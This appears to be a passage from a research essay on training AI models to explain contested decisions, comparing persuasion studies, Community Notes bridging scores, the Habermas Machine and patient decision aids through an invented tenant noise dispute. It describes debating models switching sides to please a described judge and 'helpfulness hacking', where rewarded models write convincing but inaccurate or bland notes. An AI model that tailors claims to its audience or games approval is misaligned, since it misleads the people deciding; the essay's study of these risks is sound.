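All four models were more persuasive in debates when they argued for the side they leaned toward. Yet when a separate model compared individual arguments, it rated those that models had written against their own leaning as clearer and more relevant.

Carro and colleagues take the wins as support for the hope behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when different models debated the same question, the judge still tended to pick the same side, about 84.5% of the time in one format. The researchers think its prior views played a substantial part. If the judge and the debaters had similar leanings, that could also explain the wins, because a model arguing for its own side would often be arguing for the side the judge already favored.

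The debaters also adapted to their audience. Before some debates, the researchers told a model about a judge whose views conflicted with its leaning, then let it choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, which they seldom did without a description. A reward for persuading a particular group of readers could encourage the same behavior.

No humans judged these debates, and nobody could score accuracy because the questions have no answer key. The results show which arguments win when one model is the judge, but not whether hearing both sides helps a person decide a moral question well.

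### Time and reflection

An explanation's effect on someone's opinion may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their opinions again. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

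In a separate experiment that measured behavior, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When participants got a new bonus to divide about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

The shift mostly disappeared over ten months, but this is weaker evidence that the reasons were poor than it may seem. People forget good reasons too, and over ten months they hear other arguments and read the news. The small effect that remained is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers.

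It also offers little protection in the tenant's case. The officer decides soon after reading the explanation, and her decision stands even if her opinion later reverts. The reward also depends on that decision, so an explanation whose effect vanishes within a month would earn as much as one that changed her mind permanently.

There is much less evidence about reflection. None of the studies described here tested it directly by asking some readers to think again after a pause, with no new material, and comparing them with readers who answered immediately. The judges in the COVID-19 experiment had to justify their final answers in writing, which may have made them think harder, but there was no comparison group that answered without doing so. In the experiment on incomes and grades, people who read the extremely persuasive explanations took much longer to decide and were no more accurate.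 They may have been weighing the evidence or trying to work out what to make of the exaggerated language.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections. Earlier research suggests that opinions formed with little scrutiny fade faster, so if that had happened, the AI systems' effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, the AI systems kept about 14% of their original effect and the humans kept about 5%. But both remaining effects were small and uncertain, so this is only weak evidence that people had thought the AI's arguments through.

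### The experiment that is missing

None of these seven studies used labels on contested questions to train a model to write explanations and then measured how readers' opinions changed. Palta et al. and Hackenburg et al. measured changes of judgment on questions without checkable answers, but they prompted existing models. Wen et al. trained their models, but on reading questions and programs with known answers. Li and Yin came closest with their tasks on bias and toxicity, but they adjusted numerical scores for each text and did not train a model to write.

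The claim that a vote-based reward would teach a model to persuade is therefore an inference. It rests on the earlier calculation of what the reward favors, and on evidence that explanations can move readers, often with claims they can't check, and that training can exploit what people are willing to accept. The inference seems sound to the extent that training can find explanations that move readers, but these experiments don't show how large the effect would be. A model might also learn to bring up overlooked facts, if that were the easiest way to move readers toward the pool.

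A fairly simple experiment would measure how much the choice of labelers changes readers' verdicts. A researcher could train two copies of one model on the same noise disputes, one with labels from the quiet suburb and the other with labels from the student town. New readers, randomly assigned to one of the copies, would read its explanations and decide the same set of new disputes. If readers of the suburb-trained copy sided with the neighbors more often, the labeler pool would have changed their verdicts, since the files and the training method were the same. The researcher could then show each group the other copy's explanations and count how many readers changed their minds.

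## What could be rewarded in place of a correct decision

If changing the labeler pool can change readers' verdicts, a trainer who wants to avoid this needs to score something other than the pool's votes. Alternatives include whether people who usually disagree with each other accept the explanation, whether the reader's decision fits her own values, and whether she understands the dispute.

Two invented explanations of the tenant's file help compare the possible rewards. The "neighbor's brief" argues that the tenant's conduct was unreasonable and leaves out his reply. The "full account" sets out the lease, the diary and the reply without giving a verdict. With a majority label, the brief gets a higher reward than the full account whenever it leads more officers to choose "unreasonable".

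### Acceptance by people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, adds context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes and rate one another's work, and X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original rating model. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

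r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is higher for lenient raters, and iₙ is the note's term, which is used as its score. The last part measures how well the viewpoints of the rater and the note match. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line, and their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

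The model learns all these numbers from the ratings by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of each term. The penalty weight is 0.15 for the first three terms but only 0.03 for the viewpoints, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before raising the note term. In the original version, a note appeared publicly only if its note term was at least 0.40.

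Suppose the ten labelers rate the two explanations of the tenant's file. From their earlier ratings, the model has placed the six who side with neighbors at +1 and the four who side with tenants at −1. The general mean is 0.30 and every rater term is zero. All six find the neighbor's brief helpful and none of the four do. If we ignore the penalties, the best fit solves

0.30 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.30 + iₙ − fₙ = 0,

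so the brief has a viewpoint of 0.50 and a note term of only 0.20. Five of the six and three of the four find the full account helpful. Replacing 1 and 0 with those shares, 0.83 and 0.75, gives it a viewpoint of 0.04 and a note term of 0.49. The penalties would lower both note terms slightly, but the full account would still pass 0.40 and the brief would still fail.

The size of each side has little effect on the note terms. If nine in ten raters sided with neighbors, and each side rated as before, 90% of raters would find the brief helpful and 82.5% would find the full account helpful. The brief would win a majority vote, but the note terms would stay the same as long as the viewpoints didn't change.

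Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using the note term as a training reward. A model would predict how various kinds of raters would rate a draft, and the trainer would calculate the expected note term from those predictions. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. For the tenant's file, the reward would not depend on the officer's verdict, so training would no longer directly reward moving officers from 30% to 60%.

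It would still reward approval, though, and people sometimes approve of explanations that mislead them. Wojcik and colleagues therefore tested whether the notes also informed people. In a survey of Twitter users in April 2022, people who saw a high-scoring note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. In an earlier survey, notes chosen by this kind of model reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Acceptance was less even than the design might suggest, since nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the model's choices helpful.

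The viewpoints on X closely match the political left and right. That division may be wrong for a noise dispute, where early risers may disagree with night owls of the same party. A trainer would need ratings from many such disputes to find the relevant sides.

### AI-written notes on X

X now uses data from these ratings to give a version of the language model Grok extra training on what people found helpful. This model is part of the note-writing system described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

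The researchers work on Community Notes, and they don't give the formula for the training reward. Their figures are for the whole system, which includes an ordinary version of Grok, discards weak drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings, so we can't tell how much the training contributed. Helpful status measures acceptance, which the training aimed at, rather than accuracy.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months. They gave a language model instructions and search tools without training it on ratings, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and the gap was almost the same among left-leaning raters. Right-leaning raters scored the AI notes only about 0.01 higher. A reward that averaged over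 all raters would hide this difference.

Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. But 13% of the AI notes reached Helpful status on the platform, compared with 18% of the human notes, perhaps because the AI notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings.

X also lets volunteers suggest changes to notes that an AI has drafted. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of such notes and found that human feedback generally made them more helpful. The AI was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective policy judgments. Notes of this kind mostly correct facts, so their success is weak evidence of how well the method would work for explanations of a dispute over values.

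*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that only around 10% of notes reach the public, and that many accurate but politically sensitive notes don't get enough support across groups. *Community Notes* (2025) likewise warns that the method may neglect verifiable but contentious claims.

Used as a training reward, this standard would discourage a model from mentioning divisive facts. Suppose the full account adds that a recording shows the music was loud enough to wake someone. All six labelers who side with neighbors now find the account helpful, but only one of the other four does. The note term falls from 0.49 to about 0.33, although the new fact is true and relevant.

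### Group statements from the Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google DeepMind built for disputes that involve values as well as facts. The system, called the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, writes "group statements" that people with different views can endorse.

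Small groups of UK residents, usually five people, privately wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted statements for the whole group, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains that the system kept the winner of a simulated ranked vote among 16 drafts, and produced four finalists this way, which the members ranked. The members then criticized the winning statement in writing, and the system wrote revised versions.

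The first model learned to imitate statements that participants had rated highly, and the second learned from participants' rankings. The second model only chose among drafts, but a trainer could also use its predictions as a reinforcement learning reward for the first model.

To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 six-person groups and appointed one member of each as mediator. The mediators had training and earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants still preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. They also endorsed those statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

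Criticism improved the statements further. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had spent more time on it, so the researchers also compared revisions by a machine that had seen the criticisms with revisions by one that hadn't. Groups ranked the revisions that drew on the criticisms higher.

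The statements preserved minority views. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones tended to give the minority more than its share. In the 2024 study, outside raters' judgments of whether a statement included the minority view did not differ significantly between machine and human statements, but the raters thought the machine captured the majority view better.

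A text can include the minority's reasons and still leave fewer people holding the minority's view. After groups used the machine, they were less divided and support for the majority position had grown. Groups that exchanged opinions without the machine didn't converge in this way. The researchers see this as evidence that deliberation helped people find shared perspectives, but some participants may have deferred to the majority because they could tell which view was more common.

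The voting rule doesn't guarantee that the minority's views will appear in the statement either. It elects any statement that a majority prefers to every alternative, so if the six labelers ranked the neighbor's brief first, it would win however much the other four disliked it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that designers can choose a different rule, and that an earlier system used one that counts only the most dissatisfied member. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used a similar measure, scoring each statement by its lowest approval in any group. By that measure, the brief scores zero and the full account scores 75%.

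For the tenant's file, the machine might write that neighbors should agree on quiet hours and that the landlord should insulate the floors. All ten labelers could endorse this, but the housing officer would still have to decide whether the tenant's past conduct was unreasonable, a yes-or-no question that may leave no room for compromise.

Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. The paper adds that participants' endorsement of a statement is not enough, because they must also be able to trace and contest how it represents them.

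### Common ground that is empty or wrong

A model rewarded for acceptance may learn to say very little. Li and colleagues worry that AI-written notes will converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. Suppose the entire explanation of the tenant's file were "Neighbors should treat each other with respect." If all ten labelers rated it helpful, its note term would be 0.70, above the full account's 0.49.

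Raters might instead mark such a sentence down for being useless, and there is some evidence that vague statements don't attract broader support. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used four datasets from Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. The study scored each statement by its approval in whichever of two opposing groups liked it less, and found no significant relationship between this score and the statement's ambiguity. In a second analysis, highly ambiguous statements didn't win over opponents and made supporters less enthusiastic.

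These results weaken the objection but don't remove it. Training a model on the score would push it toward any vague wording that won over both sides, even if such wording is rare. A statement can also be clear but useless, like the one about respect. Li and colleagues expect that simply maximizing the predicted score would produce bland notes, and they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research.

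Both sides can also be wrong together. If all ten labelers wrongly believe that the town bans music after eleven, they may all like an explanation that repeats the mistake. Li and colleagues use "helpfulness hacking" for the risk that a model learns to write convincing but inaccurate notes. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before X allowed AI to write notes. A trainer could run the same check on new factual notes, but no such check exists for the claim that the tenant was unreasonable.

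Acceptance across sides also depends on who is in the pool, because the rating model can only detect divisions that appear in the raters' judgments. In the quiet suburb, people who side with neighbors and people who side with tenants may all assume that everyone should be asleep by midnight. Both sides there would accept an explanation that relies on this assumption, but both sides in the student town might reject it. The note term protects a minority within the pool, but not people the trainer never recruited.

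### Decisions that fit the recipient's values

Doctors and patients often face choices with no single correct option. A patient deciding whether to have a screening test, for example, may care most about an early warning or about avoiding a false alarm. Patient decision aids describe the options and the evidence on their benefits and harms, and help patients work out what matters to them. Researchers can then check whether a patient's choice fits her stated values without deciding which choice is right.

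*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the latest review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. It covers 209 randomized trials and 71 decisions. *The Meaning of Screening* summarizes its results from more than 107,000 participants. The aids raised knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and made people 1.94 times as likely to judge risks accurately (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 2.34). People were also more likely to choose in line with their values when the aid included an exercise for clarifying them. The review found no evidence that the aids increased anxiety or regret.

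Those exercises seem to have a real but small effect on choices. *Clarifying Values*, a meta-analysis of 43 methods, found that explicit exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6).

A trainer could turn this measure into a reward. Before reading anything, the officer states how much weight she gives to a neighbor's rest and how much to freedom at home. The trainer works out which verdict those weights support and rewards the explanation if the officer reaches that verdict.

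The second step needs a rule. Suppose the trainer rates the disturbance to the neighbor at 0.6 out of 1 and the burden of keeping quiet at 0.8. If the officer gives rest a weight of w and freedom a weight of 1 − w, "unreasonable" fits her values when

0.6w > 0.8(1 − w),

which is true when w is above about 57%. This is a simple version of multicriteria decision analysis, which led to more decisions that matched people's values than the other methods in *Clarifying Values*.

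The officer supplied the weights, but the ratings of 0.6 and 0.8 came from the trainer. If the trainer rated the burden at 0.5 instead, the cutoff would fall to about 45%, and an officer with a weight of 50% would need to give the opposite verdict to earn the reward. Much of the dispute is about these ratings, so the trainer has settled part of it before the officer reads anything.

Medical researchers have found the match between patients' values and their choices hard to measure. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* found that only 13 of 86 trials had reported it. Even the tests of knowledge lacked a common standard, since researchers had written 36 of the 59 from scratch, each for a single study. Poor reporting also left the risk of bias from unblinded participants or staff mostly unclear in 161 of the 209 trials in the Cochrane review.

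There may also be little room for improvement. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found only one study that had measured whether people's choices matched their values. In that study, 94.2% of people with an aid chose consistently with their values, compared with 92.7% of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

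Small effects make a weak training signal. If 20% of readers would otherwise choose against their values and an explanation reduced that share to 16%, a trial would need roughly 1,400 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trainer would probably need a simulated reader, as HD-RL did, and the simulated reader would have to predict people's values as well as their choices.

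How clear readers feel about their values would be easier to measure than whether their choices match those values, but it is a poor substitute. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) found that a values clarification exercise improved the match between people's values and choices without making them feel clearer about their values or less conflicted about the decision.

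The tenant's case raises a more basic problem because the housing officer is deciding about two other people, whereas a patient choosing her own treatment can sensibly use her own values as the standard. If the officer loves silence and thinks little of anyone who plays loud music, this reward favors explanations that help her act on those attitudes. The trainer could use the housing association's stated priorities instead, but the tenant and the neighbor may disagree about those too.

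### Values that the explanation has changed

An explanation can also change the values that the trainer uses to score it. Suppose an officer initially gives the neighbor's rest a weight of 50%, which fits "not unreasonable" under the first rule. She reads an explanation that vividly describes the neighbor's sleepless nights, raises the weight to 60%, and answers "unreasonable". Her decision fits her new values, so the explanation earns the full reward if the trainer measures her values after she reads it, but the decision counts as a mismatch if the trainer measures them beforehand.

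Measuring the officer's values beforehand removes the incentive to change them, but it also penalizes explanations that teach her something. An officer who has never lived below a noisy neighbor may not know what months of broken sleep are like, and may have good reason to care more about rest once she does. Her first answer was her own, but she gave it without knowing much about the problem.

Neither moment gives a neutral measurement. The trainer could measure the officer's values before she reads, after she reads, and again after she hears the best case for the other side, and accept only the changes that remain. This would catch some superficial influence, because opposing arguments reversed many of the shifts in the persuasion experiments. But it assumes the opposing case is equally good, and a strong one might undo a change she had good reason to make.

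### Stating both sides

An officer who understands a dispute can, among other things, explain each side's case in a way that its supporters accept. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) describes an experiment based on this idea. Participants argued for their own position or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing. Those who took the opposite position tried to convince a judge that they held it, and a better performance earned a larger reward.

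A trainer could adapt this by asking the officer to write both cases after she reads an explanation. The six labelers who side with the neighbor judge her version of the neighbor's case, and the four who side with the tenant judge her version of his. Let N and T be the shares who accept her version as a fair statement of their own view. The explanation's reward is

R = min(N, T).

The reward is the lower of the two shares, regardless of the officer's verdict. Using the lower share stops an explanation from earning more by perfecting one side's case and neglecting the other. Suppose officers who read only the file average 80% acceptance for the neighbor's case and 40% for the tenant's. The full account raises the tenant's figure to 70%, so the reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The neighbor's brief raises the neighbor's figure to 95% but leaves the tenant's at 40%, so the reward stays at 0.40.

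The labelers are better qualified for this job. Nobody can check whether they are right about the tenant, but they are good judges of whether someone has described their own view fairly. In this respect the test resembles a forecast of the pool's votes, although it covers the reasons behind the votes rather than the percentages. The standard is the same whether the pool splits 9–1 or 6–4, but with a 9–1 split only one person judges the tenant's case, and if the pool were unanimous against the tenant, nobody would.

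People can also pass this test without understanding much. An officer could copy sentences from the explanation or learn the phrases each side likes to hear. Labelers may accept a flattering version of their view more readily than an accurate one, and people on the same side may have different reasons. Changing the facts would make the test harder, because copied phrases wouldn't help much. For example, the officer could predict how each side would respond if the tenant had laid thick carpets, and the trainer could then check the predictions with the labelers.

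The trainer must also decide which views count as sides. A labeler might think the landlord is to blame for the thin floors, and a test that allows only two sides would leave that view out.

### Questions with answers inside the dispute

Parts of a contested question often do have answers. The tenant's file raises several:

- Does the lease set a cutoff time for music?
- On how many nights does the diary record music after eleven?
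- Did the volume fall after the landlord's first letter?
- How much sound passes through the floors?

The file contains the answers to the first two questions, and recordings and an inspection could provide the others. A trainer could apply the outcome-grounded explanation reward only to these questions and not to the verdict. The reward would then work as it did for the Reddit posts, with a known answer in the formula. For example, if the officer states a probability that the volume fell, the trainer can apply a proper scoring rule once recordings show whether it did.

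This proposal has better evidence than the other two. In the decision aid trials, materials that left the choice to patients improved their knowledge and nearly doubled their chance of judging risks accurately. The researchers could measure both against medical evidence, although nobody could say which treatment a patient ought to prefer. These improvements were also far larger than the effect on how well patients' choices matched their values.

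The main weakness is that somebody has to choose the questions. Suppose eight of ten yes-or-no questions concern the neighbor's lost sleep and two concern the tenant's side. Readers of an explanation that teaches only the neighbor's facts get the eight right. If they guess on the other two, they get one more right on average, for a score of 90%. A balanced explanation that leaves readers 80% accurate on everything scores lower. With five questions for each side, the one-sided explanation scores 75% and the balanced one still scores 80%. The choice of questions has changed which explanation the training favors, even though the facts are the same in both tests.

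It would help to let each side nominate half of the questions, and to draw the questions at random from a long list so that the model can't teach only what the test covers. But the two sides may disagree about which facts matter most, and counting every question equally is also a judgment about what matters. For example, the neighbor's supporters may care most about how often she woke up, while the tenant's may care most about whether he tried to be quieter.

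### Understanding that leaves the decision open

Two officers could state both cases perfectly, answer every factual question correctly and still reach opposite verdicts. Their explanations would earn the same reward. This looks like a serious gap if explanations are meant to help people decide, because the reward would be the same whether an officer weighed the evidence carefully or understood it all and then tossed a coin.

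A defender could reply that the trainer has no independent way to know which verdict is better, so the reward shouldn't favor either. Understanding also rules out some bad decisions. For example, an officer who knows that the lease sets no cutoff time can't condemn the tenant for breaking one. She may still find two verdicts defensible, and her test scores won't show which is better.

The reward can also fail to penalize an attempt to influence an officer's verdict. An explanation could teach every fact and present both cases fairly, then end with "Most sensible people would side with the neighbor." If that sentence moved ten officers in a hundred to "unreasonable", their scores for understanding might not change. To detect this, the trainer would also have to record the officers' verdicts and compare them with those of officers who read the same explanation without its last sentence.
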